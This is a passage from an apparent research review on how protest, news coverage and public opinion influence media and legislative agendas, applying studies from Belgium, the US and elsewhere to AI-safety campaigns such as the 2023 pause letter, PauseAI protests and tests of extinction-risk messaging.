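
More coverage can hurt a campaign if journalists treat the campaigners as the problem. Wasow (2020) studied this in *Agenda Seeding*, using data on Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He compared the timing of protests with 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers. To see how reporters described the events, he also collected 3,213 articles published within three days of a random sample of protests.

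In Wasow's model, protesters' tactics influence what the coverage is about, while violence by the police or vigilantes mainly affects how much coverage there is. When protesters stay peaceful, reporters tend to write about rights. If the authorities then attack them, coverage increases greatly but is still about rights. When protesters use violence, reporters tend to write about riots and disorder, even if the police are violent too.

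His results broadly fit this model. Nonviolent protest, particularly when it met repression, increased coverage of civil rights, while violence by protesters shifted the news towards what he calls "social control". Movement leaders often held marches in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news, and they chose Selma, Alabama, partly because it was close to television stations in Montgomery.

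This is better evidence of campaigners' own influence than the Belgian study, because the choice of tactics changed what the news was about. It doesn't show that protest was the only cause, since Wasow notes that coverage of civil rights also rose when Congress was considering civil rights bills. The lessons for AI are limited because AI protesters have mostly been peaceful and have rarely been met with force. In the model, that combination produces some coverage of the protesters' demands, but not much. Wasow quotes a reporter's view that even an unprecedented picket line in Mississippi was "a dull story" without violence.

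### AI coverage after ChatGPT

To apply these tests to AI campaigns, researchers need to know how news coverage was changing before the campaigns began. AI coverage had already increased greatly before the campaigns of 2023, after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles mentioning AI, published on 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. The abstract calls this a tenfold increase, but the averages imply a little over sixfold. Some of the increase may come from the search method, since the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones.

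The share of articles with language about danger, such as words for risk, crime or weapons, also grew, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Multiplying these shares by the monthly averages gives about 50 such articles a month before the release and 377 after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317. More than four-fifths of the growth in articles with danger language therefore came from the overall growth in AI news.

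Much of this language was about harms other than catastrophe. Ryazanov and colleagues also read 400 sentences containing danger language and found that AI was the source of the danger about twice as often after the release as before it. They attribute the increase mainly to specific abuses such as fraud, and secondarily to broad or unspecified threats. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports a similar imbalance in Sweden, where articles about short-term risks increased sharply from January 2023 and those about long-term risks only modestly. Most of the Swedish articles made no central argument about risk.

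A larger international sample suggests that catastrophic risk remained a minority subject in AI news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk, which they defined to include human extinction and loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI. Those roughly 1,180 articles were less than 3% of the 42,853 AI articles collected. The figures cannot show whether the share rose after any particular campaign because they pool almost three years of coverage.

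### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Attention was therefore high and rising when the letter appeared. In the Belgian study's terms, the letter could at best have extended an existing rise. It is hard to say whether it did. The articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected cover the two months after the letter, and the share of language about warnings in AI news tripled after ChatGPT's release. But they compare everything before the release with everything after it, which mixes the letter's effect with those of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and competing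 products.

The article totals cannot show whether the letter had a large effect on coverage or none. The monthly average of 842 implies about 5,050 articles in the six months after ChatGPT's release. If 500 of them would not have existed without the letter, the average without it would still have been about 760 a month, nearly six times the earlier level. Yet 500 extra articles would be a remarkable success for one open letter.

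The effect of the second 2023 statement on news coverage is even harder to assess. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ryazanov and colleagues collected articles only up to 31 May, one day later. Attention was probably already rising, because the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google at the start of May and spoken publicly about the dangers, and OpenAI's chief executive had testified in the US Senate on 16 May. No published study appears to compare coverage of extinction risk in the weeks before and after the statement.

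On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories ranged from Bengio and Hinton to Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. AI had by then been a major news subject for almost three years, so the statement is not a test of whether a campaign can succeed when AI gets little attention.

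Attention to superintelligence in particular might be different. A book on the subject by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had come out five weeks earlier and may already have increased that attention. There seems to be no published weekly count for this statement either, so nobody can say which of the five Belgian patterns it followed.

Researchers could fill some of these gaps with little effort. Ryazanov and colleagues recorded each article's publication date, so researchers could count the articles about extinction or loss of control in each week before and after the pause letter. To make the comparison fair, they would need to exclude articles about the letter itself and look for a change beyond the trend that GPT-4 had already started. The result would still be uncertain, because the two weeks between GPT-4's release and the letter are a short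 time to establish a trend. But it would be better evidence of the letter's effect than the fame of its signatories, which many judgements of these letters seem to rely on.

The Belgian results are also of limited use for predicting coverage of letters. Unlike a protest by unknown people, a letter may get coverage because a famous scientist or a company's chief executive signed it, whatever else is in the news.

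### Street protests about AI

AI protests have been much smaller than the demonstrations in the academic studies. On 13 May 2024 PauseAI held protests in several countries, a week before governments met in Seoul to discuss AI safety. About 20 people took part in London. The smallest demonstrations in Jennings and Saunders's study had around 500 participants, so it makes little sense to apply their estimate of one extra article for each 5,000 people to a crowd this small.

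OpenAI introduced a new model, GPT-4o, on the day of the protest, and the summit followed a week later. Even if AI news increased sharply that week, it would be almost impossible to tell how much the protesters contributed. If the findings from Brussels apply here, a planned summit would not have helped the protesters get much coverage either.

Other protests had narrower targets. In June 2025 PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise about safety testing when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September 2025 individual activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. These cases may be more informative than a general call for a pause. The press rarely covers a company's testing record for a single model, so researchers could count the articles about it before the protest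 and check whether any later ones went beyond the protest itself.

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have done this for any AI protest. Press reports show that some protests got coverage, but they leave out the ones journalists ignored. The incidents of summer 2026 make recent protests especially hard to interpret. In Belgium, coverage rose most when a protest followed a serious incident and attention was already rising, but those are also the conditions in which coverage would have been most likely to grow without a protest.

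Organisers could produce better evidence. A network with local groups in many cities could choose at random which groups protest in a given week and which wait a month. Comparing local news in the two sets of cities would show how much coverage the protests added, since national events would affect both sets alike. With enough cities, the organisers could repeat the comparison in a quiet month and after an incident, which would directly test whether the added coverage depends on how much attention the issue was already getting.

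## When protest and public opinion move legislatures and governments

News coverage is valuable to campaigners partly because politicians follow the news, but coverage and the protest behind it may not change what governments and legislatures do. Most researchers who study these effects measure only how much attention a government or legislature gives an issue. By that measure, a law that restricts asylum counts as a response to a demonstration for asylum seekers just as much as a law that helps them.

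### Demonstrations and official agendas in Belgium

For *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest* (2012), Walgrave and Vliegenthart compiled records of 3,839 Belgian demonstrations between 1993 and 2000, with about four million participants. They sorted the demonstrations into 25 issues, along with 10,556 parliamentary questions, 5,088 cabinet decisions and 1,198 laws. About half of the demonstrations appear only in police archives, so a record based on newspapers alone would have missed them.

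Each additional demonstration on an issue raised the number of cabinet decisions about it in the following week by 0.7%, but the number of participants had no measurable effect on those decisions. The number of laws about an issue rose by about 0.9% over the next three months when demonstrations on it had 1,000 more participants on average, which is roughly double the average size of about 1,050. More frequent demonstrations had no effect on the number of laws. Neither frequency nor size had a measurable effect on parliamentary questions in general.

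These effects are small. The cabinet took about 0.67 decisions a week on the average issue, so one demonstration added about 0.005 decisions in the following week. At that rate, one extra decision would take more than 200 demonstrations, spread over different weeks.

The result for laws is also weaker than it looks, because Walgrave and Vliegenthart used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction. This halves the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. For the effect of protest size on laws, the p-value is just under 5% in a one-tailed test and about 9% in the more usual two-tailed test. The cabinet result is statistically significant in both.

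Parliament did respond to demonstrations about the environment, transport, defence, development aid and energy. Walgrave and Vliegenthart report that an extra demonstration on one of these issues raised the number of parliamentary questions by 12.6%, although strictly this estimate measures how much more parliament responded to these demonstrations than to others. They had expected a difference because the environmental, peace and third-world movements were political outsiders with few other ways to get attention. Many other Belgian groups sat on official advisory bodies and used protest as a last resort.

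The study does not test whether protest has more effect when earlier attention is high. Its models control for earlier attention, which makes it less likely that an existing trend explains the results, but they assume that a demonstration changes attention by the same percentage on every issue. The cabinet took about 3.1 decisions a week on social questions and 0.14 on energy, so a 0.7% rise means about 0.022 extra decisions a week on social questions and 0.001 on energy. Protest therefore appears to add more decisions where attention is already high, but this difference follows from the assumption of an equal percentage change.

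### The route through the news

Protest can also reach politicians indirectly. In the Belgian data, larger demonstrations increased television and newspaper coverage of their issue, and more coverage led to more parliamentary questions the following week. More questions then led to more cabinet decisions and laws on the issue, and each cabinet decision raised the number of laws in the following months by about 3%. A large demonstration could therefore influence legislation even if no legislator reacted to it directly. However, only a small part of the effect carries over at each step.

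In their six-country study, Vliegenthart and colleagues examined the link between news coverage and parliamentary questions, using 62,312 questions and 157,707 newspaper stories. In the five countries analysed together, a rise of one percentage point in an issue's share of protest coverage predicted a rise of 0.013 points in its share of questions. When they added newspaper coverage of the issue in general, the estimate for protest coverage fell to −0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that protest coverage has its whole effect by leading newspapers to publish more about the issue, and that members of parliament respond to those other stories.

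The size of the estimates gives some reason to doubt this. In their models, one point of protest coverage raised general coverage by 0.014 points, and one point of general coverage raised questions by 0.184 points. Multiplying the two gives an effect of protest coverage on questions, through general coverage, of about 0.003 points. Yet adding general coverage to the model lowered the estimate for protest by 0.017 points. Much of that drop may occur because issues that are in the news more attract both more protest and more questions. News coverage would then account for why protest and questions rise together, but protest itself would contribute little.

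In Belgium, which Vliegenthart and colleagues analysed separately, demonstrations in police records had no measurable effect on general newspaper coverage, but demonstrations that newspapers reported did. The effect therefore depended heavily on which protests journalists chose to report. The earlier Belgian study did find that demonstrations raised coverage, but it looked for effects within a day. The six-country study used monthly data and could not detect effects that began and ended within the same month.

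Politicians have different reasons to react to the news. Walgrave and Vliegenthart point out that opposition members use it to find material against the government. Ministers would know about a large march against their own policy even if no newspaper or opposition politician mentioned it. Citing a 2018 study by Swen Hutter and Rens Vliegenthart, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that opposition parties may respond more than governing parties, and that a party may respond more quickly on an issue that voters associate with it. If so, a parliament's average response could hide a strong reaction from one or two parties.

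The type of political system might also matter. In majoritarian systems such as the United Kingdom, a few parties hold most of the power, while in consensus systems such as the Netherlands, many parties share it and one of them may raise an issue before anyone protests. Vliegenthart and colleagues therefore expected protest to influence the press more in majoritarian systems. Their main model supports this, but including the difference raised the share of variance explained only from 68.40% to 68.41%. In a second analysis, the printed estimates show the opposite pattern, with an indirect effect on parliament of 0.0004 in majoritarian systems and 0.0010 in consensus systems. Neither result is strong enough to rely on.

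### Direct, indirect and joint effects

Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, distinguishes three ways a movement could change policy. In the direct-effect model, the movement changes policy without outside support. In the indirect-effect model, protest first wins over political allies or the public, who then bring about the change. In the joint-effect model, protest affects policy only when the movement has political allies or favourable public opinion at the same time. The last two models differ in timing, because an indirect effect happens in two steps and a joint effect in one.

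He compared the models using protests by the US ecology, antinuclear and peace movements between 1975 and 1995. He measured policy by government spending because dollars are comparable from year to year, whereas laws differ greatly in how much they change. He concluded that movements have little, if any, effect on policy, and that any effect depends on protest, powerful allies and favourable public opinion occurring together.

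Giugni also expected governments to resist more when a demand threatened what they saw as core interests of the state, and to have less freedom to act in foreign policy than in domestic policy. The peace movement faced both obstacles. The antinuclear movement challenged a core interest in domestic policy, while the ecology movement mostly raised domestic issues on which people broadly agreed.

In the same year, Jon Agnone proposed a closely related amplification model, in which public opinion has more influence on legislation when there is more protest. A version of the first section's equation, with policy output as the outcome and public priority in place of prior attention, shows how the two models are related:

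Y(t+1) = a + bC(t) + dP(t) + j[C(t) × P(t)]

Here Y is policy output, such as an issue's share of new laws, C is the amount of protest, P is the priority the public gives the issue, and a is again the baseline. One more unit of protest adds b + jP to policy output, and one more unit of public priority adds d + jC. If protest has a direct effect, b is above zero. If protest amplifies public opinion, d and j are both above zero, so public opinion affects policy on its own but has a larger effect with protest. If protest and public opinion are both necessary, as in a strict reading of the joint-effect model, b and d are zero and only j is above zero.

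Suppose that protest has no effect on its own in either model (b = 0). Under amplification, public opinion affects policy without protest (d = 0.2), and protest strengthens that effect (j = 0.02). Under a strict joint effect, public opinion affects policy only when there is also protest (d = 0, j = 0.04). If public priority is 10 and nobody protests, amplification predicts 2 extra units of policy and the joint-effect model predicts none. With 5 units of protest, they predict 3 and 2. With protest but no public concern, both predict none. Because j is positive in both models, researchers also need to estimate the effect of public opinion without protest to tell them apart.

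Bernardi and colleagues tested for direct effects and amplification in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, using data from 1974 to 2011, though no country's data cover the whole period. A one-point rise in the share of survey respondents who named an issue as the country's most important problem raised the issue's share of laws by about 0.06 points a year later. In their model, about a third of any unusual rise or fall in an issue's share of laws disappears each year, so if the public's greater concern lasted, the effect would build up to about 0.2 points (0.064/0.325).

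Protest had no such effect. Its estimated effects were slightly negative and smaller than their margins of error. The estimates for amplification were positive but far too uncertain to support the model across all issues.

Separate analyses of 12 issues gave more mixed results. Protest had a positive direct effect on social welfare legislation and a negligible negative effect on defence legislation. It amplified public priorities on education, housing and unemployment. Some of these results could be due to chance, since 12 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time. But three positive results out of 12 would be unusual if protest never amplified public priorities.

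Unemployment fits the amplification model best because it ranked high among both the public and protesters. Education and housing are harder to explain because the public rarely named them as the most important issue. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that politicians anticipated trouble on issues that affect people's daily lives and acted before these became prominent. If they are right, polls of current concern would not measure the growth in concern that politicians expected.

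### Hearings that come before protest

Sometimes officials act first, and a congressional hearing then gives campaigners a date, a place to gather and a sign that somebody may listen. In Soule and colleagues' study of the US women's movement, for example, protest followed hearings rather than causing them. But according to Walgrave and Vliegenthart, the number of women's organisations and the events they held did affect Congress. The study is therefore evidence against protest as a cause of attention, but not against advocacy as a whole.

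Many other studies could not have detected this pattern. Walgrave and Vliegenthart reviewed 11 American studies of movements and political attention. Eight used yearly data, and seven compared movement activity with attention in the same period. If a hearing in March prompts a protest in May, yearly data count both in the same year and don't show which came first.

Reverse causation can also hide a real effect. People often protest because policy is moving against them, as US environmental groups did when President Reagan cut environmental spending in the 1980s. Protest then rises while spending falls, even if the cuts would have been deeper without the protest. This may partly explain why Bernardi and colleagues obtained slightly negative estimates.

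### Mostly small effects on public opinion

Even if legislators ignored protests, protests could influence them by changing public priorities. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, examines 14 protest movements between 2017 and 2022. It combines records of protests with Twitter posts, Google searches and several large surveys, one of which interviewed about 1,000 people a day.

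Online interest in a movement's issue rose sharply when protests began, but returned to its earlier level within two weeks. The share of Americans who named the issue as one of the country's most important problems also rose. However, this rise almost disappeared when Gethin and Pons looked only at six movements that no particular event had triggered. It was also close to zero when they compared counties with more and less protest. Events that prompted the protests may therefore have changed people's priorities more than the protests did.

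Protests had almost no effect on policy views or voting intentions. The exception was the Black Lives Matter movement after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, when Americans' views on race became more liberal. Even these results depended partly on the method, and the protests' effect is hard to separate from that of the killing and its exceptional news coverage. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because the Women's March of 2017 drew over four million people in its first two weeks but did not consistently change opinions.

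Public priorities influence laws, but protest rarely seems to change those priorities, so it appears to have little effect on laws through public opinion. However, the comparison between counties could miss effects that spread through national news, and a few years of data cannot rule out slow changes. Gethin and Pons cite evidence that the 1970 Earth Day protests increased long-term support for the environment, but only among people who were of school age at the time.

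### How individual politicians react

Experiments avoid the problem of reverse causation because researchers decide who sees what. Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, showed 269 Belgian politicians two invented television reports about a demonstration for asylum seekers. Most of the politicians were members of the national or regional parliaments, and 12 were ministers. The researchers randomly varied whether the protesters in the reports were peaceful, united, numerous and committed. In one version, for example, about 500 people took part, fewer than expected, and in another more than 5,000 did, more than expected.

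The politicians then rated the issue's importance, their agreement with the protesters and their willingness to act, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A larger turnout and a united message each raised all three ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Peaceful behaviour increased agreement by about 0.4 points but had no clear effect on importance or willingness to act. Average willingness to act was 5.3 when the protesters had all four qualities and 4.2 when they had none.

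The politicians' own views mattered much more. Predicted ratings of the issue's importance ranged from about 3 for the least sympathetic type of politician to over 9 for the most sympathetic. But in 48 tests, Wouters and Walgrave found no significant difference in how much the features of a protest affected different politicians.

One of those tests bears directly on the prior-attention claim because it compared politicians who had named asylum or immigration as one of their three main working issues with those who had not. The first group was more willing to act whichever report they saw, but a large or united protest did not move them measurably more than it moved the others. For individual politicians, it therefore seems more likely that prior attention increases willingness to act independently of protest than that it is necessary for protest to work. The evidence is limited because comparing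 two halves of a sample is about twice as uncertain as estimating one average effect, so a difference would have had to be about as large as the effects themselves to show up. Asylum was also a familiar political dispute in Belgium, even for politicians who did not specialise in it.

The experiment has other limits. Every politician saw a demonstration, so the experiment compares stronger protests with weaker ones rather than protest with no protest. The two reports each politician saw were opposites on every feature, which may have drawn attention to the differences. It is also much easier for politicians to say they would consider asking a question in parliament than to get a law passed.

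### Why the findings differ

Many of the apparent contradictions disappear once one compares what each study measured.

| Study | Outcome | Period over which effects could appear | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wouters and Walgrave | Belgian politicians' views and intentions | Minutes | 0.3 to 0.4 points out of 10 for a larger or more united protest |
| Walgrave and Vliegenthart | Belgian cabinet decisions | A week | 0.7% more per demonstration |
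| Walgrave and Vliegenthart | Belgian parliamentary questions | A week | None in general |
| Walgrave and Vliegenthart | Belgian laws | Up to three months | 0.9% more per 1,000 extra participants on average, but uncertain |
| Vliegenthart and colleagues | Parliamentary questions in six countries | One to two months | Small, and tied to press coverage |
| Bernardi and colleagues | Laws in four countries | A year or more | None in general |

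The period each data point covers matters because short-lived attention almost vanishes in annual data. Suppose ten demonstrations in one week raise cabinet attention by about 7% the next week and have no effect after that. If attention is otherwise equal every week, the rise over the year is only about 0.14%. Researchers with weekly data might detect the effect, but those with annual data almost certainly would not. But a rise that disappears within a week is of little use to campaigners who want a law that takes a year to pass.

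American research generally suggests that movements have more influence early in the legislative process. Of the studies that Walgrave and Vliegenthart reviewed, one found that the number of environmental organisations affected congressional hearings but not laws, and another found no direct effect of protest on environmental legislation. A third, however, found that both protest and work through official channels affected laws.

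Belgium does not fit this pattern. Protest had the least effect on parliamentary questions there, even though issues can easily be raised that way. This is probably because Belgian governments initiate almost all successful bills, and a parliamentary question is not an early step toward a law, whereas a congressional hearing can be. Belgian protesters therefore have good reason to target the cabinet. In the United States, a committee may be a better target because Congress has much more power of its own.

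The studies also measure protest differently. Walgrave and Vliegenthart counted demonstrations, including many that no newspaper reported, whereas the six-country study mostly counted protests that newspapers had covered. Bernardi and colleagues used each issue's share of all protest, which falls when people protest more about other issues, even if the number demonstrating about that issue stays the same.

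None of the three large studies of official agendas estimates how the effect of protest varies with the arena's own earlier attention, which would be the most direct test of the prior-attention claim. They provide better evidence on protest's average effect, which seems to be small and often limited to a particular arena or issue.

### What may carry over to AI

These studies contain almost nothing about technology policy. Walgrave and Vliegenthart recorded no demonstrations about science in eight years and only about one law on the subject. Bernardi and colleagues left science out because they lacked data on protest or public priorities. Any lesson for AI therefore rests on comparisons with other issues.

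The amplification and joint-effect models suggest that AI protests have been poorly placed to influence policy, because the effect of protest depends on how much priority the public gives an issue. In autumn 2026, American voters still ranked AI only in the middle of the list, although many considered it dangerous. Protest can sometimes work on issues that rank low in polls, such as education and housing, but people deal with schools and rents all the time. Job losses from AI could become a similar issue. The possible loss of control over a future system is much more remote from daily life, and legislators may doubt that anyone will base their vote on it.

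AI may also resemble nuclear power more than ordinary environmental policy. Governments that consider advanced AI important to their military or economic strength would treat a demand to halt its development as a threat to a core interest. In Giugni's scheme, that makes the protesters less likely to succeed. A demand for independent safety testing is less threatening, because developers could continue their work while complying.

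Other findings are more encouraging for campaigners. Wouters and Walgrave expect protest to influence politicians more on newer issues than on asylum, where most politicians had already made up their minds. In Belgium, demonstrations worked best for groups without regular access to government. That might help small protest networks, though it would not apply in the same way to policy organisations that already meet officials.

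The small size of their protests is a serious problem for the protest networks. Even the 500-person demonstration in the experiment was far larger than PauseAI's London protest in May 2024. Such a small crowd gives politicians little reason to think that many voters agree with it. A united message could partly make up for this, but groups whose demands range from audits to a halt would find it difficult to agree on one. A broad coalition might therefore draw more people but have a less clear message.

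The technical content of AI policy also makes it harder for protesters to shape. A march can show ministers that people are worried, but a law on testing has to specify which models it covers, who examines them and what happens if they fail. Protesters can leave those details to officials, who may choose weak rules, or to specialists who have a draft ready. Demonstrations are only one part of a movement's work, as shown by the women's organisations that influenced Congress when protest did not.

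## Public attention to AI and the framing of its risks

Most research on protest and lawmaking leaves out technology policy, but one study directly tests whether Congress follows public attention to AI. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. The data cover an early stage of the debate, from January 2017 to December 2019, ending nearly three years before ChatGPT was released.

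Schiff used keywords to identify the frames in these texts. A frame is a way of describing an issue that presents certain aspects of it as the problem. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of growth and productivity, the ethics frame covers bias, transparency, human rights and safety, and the competition frame covers the contest with China. A text could use several frames or none. Catastrophic risk had no separate category and would probably have counted as ethics, if the keywords detected it at all.

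### Who followed whom, 2017 to 2019

To find out who led, Schiff used vector autoregression, which predicts several series from one another's past. One equation predicts how much members of Congress tweet about AI this week from how much Congress, the public and the newspaper each wrote about it in the previous two weeks. Two more equations do the same for the public and the newspaper. As in Vliegenthart and colleagues' Granger tests, the public leads Congress in a statistical sense if the public's past tweets improve the prediction of Congress's tweets.

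In these models, public attention accounted for 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention to AI, and Congress did not lead the public. The public also led Congress in attention to innovation, but not measurably in attention to ethics or competition.

A separate set of models compared congressional and public tweets within the same week. The table gives the change in congressional tweets associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in public tweets.

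| Frame | Extra congressional tweets a week | Increase over the usual level | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff reasonably concludes that the public had no special role in drawing Congress's attention to ethics, but the figures do not show that the public had less influence on attention to ethics than on attention to innovation. The p-values imply a standard error of nearly 0.2 tweets for each estimate, about as large as the gap between the two. The public may have had a real effect on attention to ethics that was too small to detect in 413 congressional tweets.

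The percentages are also uncertain because they are based on a baseline of 6.66 congressional tweets a week, but 1,477 tweets over three years averages about 9.4 a week. Against that average, the overall increase would be closer to 16%.

Comparisons within one week cannot show which group moved first, and a scandal or a product launch could have prompted both groups to tweet. Vector autoregression helps establish the order of events but does not rule out common causes, and Schiff's models did not account for elections or focusing events.

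*Who Leads? Who Follows?* (Barberá et al., 2019), an earlier study of Congress and Twitter across 100 policy topics, found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities, though more attentive groups, such as party supporters, had a modest influence. This may be compatible with Schiff's result, despite the apparent conflict, because Schiff's "public" resembles those attentive groups. People who put #AI in their tweets between 2017 and 2019 were unusually interested in the subject, and many probably worked in technology.

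Congress became much more interested in AI ethics without a comparable change among the public. The share of Congress's AI tweets that used the ethics frame rose from almost zero to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Academics and civil society groups may have caused the shift in Congress, since they were publishing a great deal on AI ethics at the time, but Schiff did not measure their activity.

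Specialists seem to have led the debate in Sweden too. *Setting the AI Agenda* examined 74 newspaper opinion pieces published up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians wrote 14. Long-term or existential risk was central to 11 of the pieces. None of those 11 came from a politician or a non-governmental organisation, and none of the academics who wrote them was a computer scientist. One mathematician wrote four of them, so a few people produced much of the published argument about catastrophe. The study did not examine whether these articles influenced parliament.

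### Concern is not priority

Surveys have asked about AI far more often since ChatGPT's release, but many measure only concern. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults conducted between 30 July and 4 August 2025. It asked "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?" and listed "Loss of human oversight in AI use" among them. The headline figure of 85% concerned includes 27% who were only "somewhat" concerned, which leaves 58% who were more concerned than that. Respondents also did not have to weigh this worry against other problems, such as rent or crime.

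The balance between hope and worry varies greatly between surveys. In Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), 36% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI and 33% were more concerned. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that half of American adults were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited. Futurism described a survey of over 1,400 Californians in which 55% were more concerned and 33% were more excited. These gaps are so large that question wording and sampling probably matter more than the three- or four-point rises Fathom recorded over a year. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey, describes American views as mixed.

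Survey results are more consistent on the public's priorities, which new laws tended to follow in Bernardi and colleagues' data. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for public engagement with AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. David Shor's polling from autumn 2026 suggests that AI was still not a leading priority for Americans.

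People can be very concerned about twenty issues but can name only one as the most important, so concern and priority can differ widely. Experts' answers show the same effect. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on 3,718 answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3% mentioned existential threat. The other 97% may have considered it serious but worried more about other risks, such as misuse.

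### Did fear of losing control collapse?

In 2026 an advocate of more concrete campaign messages cited Seismic as evidence that public concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more warnings about extinction. If true, this would worry groups whose campaigns rely on such warnings.

The claim is poorly supported. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release that announced the five-country survey, reports no such decline. Its 67% figure is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with two Seismic authors, reports that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls.

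A single survey in June 2025 could not have measured a two-year decline without a comparison to an earlier poll, and a difference in wording between the two could easily produce a gap of 31 points. In the Verasight survey, counting "somewhat concerned" responses or leaving them out changes the result by 27 points on its own. Until someone identifies both polls and their questions, campaigners should not rely on the figure.

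### Why warnings of extinction might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues argue against messages about extinction from AI. They say that three years of prominent warnings have not produced mass mobilisation, and they propose three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they encounter them. They underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios in which AI improves itself rapidly seem unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience, and an AI takeover, unlike unemployment, has no precedent they can draw on.

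All the authors work for organisations with a professional interest in public campaigns or AI policy. Their affiliations are no reason to dismiss their argument, but the evidence for it is uneven. The three barriers come from general psychology, and the paper does not test whether any of them explains how people respond to warnings about AI.

Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for the theory. The paper cites *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as an example of successful communication, although the film was full of death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that audiences in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. This could explain why nuclear war felt less abstract than an AI takeover, but not why the film's reminders of death failed to put people off. If the reply is right, abstraction is probably a bigger obstacle than fear of death.

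People may not need a personal stake in AI to be concerned about it. *What's scaring people about AI?* by Travis M. describes a study in which 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. Participants worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. People may still need a personal stake before they give up an evening to attend a meeting, but a survey of concerns cannot show whether they do.

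Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, each respondent saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas ordinary surveys let them rate everything as important.

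Of the six message themes, jobs did best, closely followed by children, and existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, which is further evidence that fear of death is not the main reason existential risk messages did poorly.

These scores rank the 18 messages and their themes against each other, but they don't measure how many people any message would persuade to write to their representative. Respondents only chose between messages and didn't have to act on them. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on each theme, and one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average.

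The focus groups suggest that a message can win this kind of comparison without leading to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Evidence on willingness to act

Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers combined their willingness to act into an index. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Because the top score is exactly 100, the index is probably relative, in which case 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

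Extinction ranked last in both the British and American tests, so the result is probably not an accident of one set of messages. The other themes ranked less consistently. Environmental harm ranked first in Britain but was not among the six themes tested in America, and jobs did much better in America than in Britain. Campaigners looking for the best message therefore need to consider which themes a test left out.

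A message's average effect may also be the wrong measure for a small movement. Suppose one message makes 20% of listeners slightly more likely to sign a petition, while another leaves 99% unmoved and persuades 1% to volunteer every week. The first would score higher in almost any message test, but the second might build a stronger organisation. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger mobilised many people already in AI safety, and suggest these people are unusual. The people who start campaigns are often unusual, but a campaign that needs millions of voters cannot rely on such people alone.

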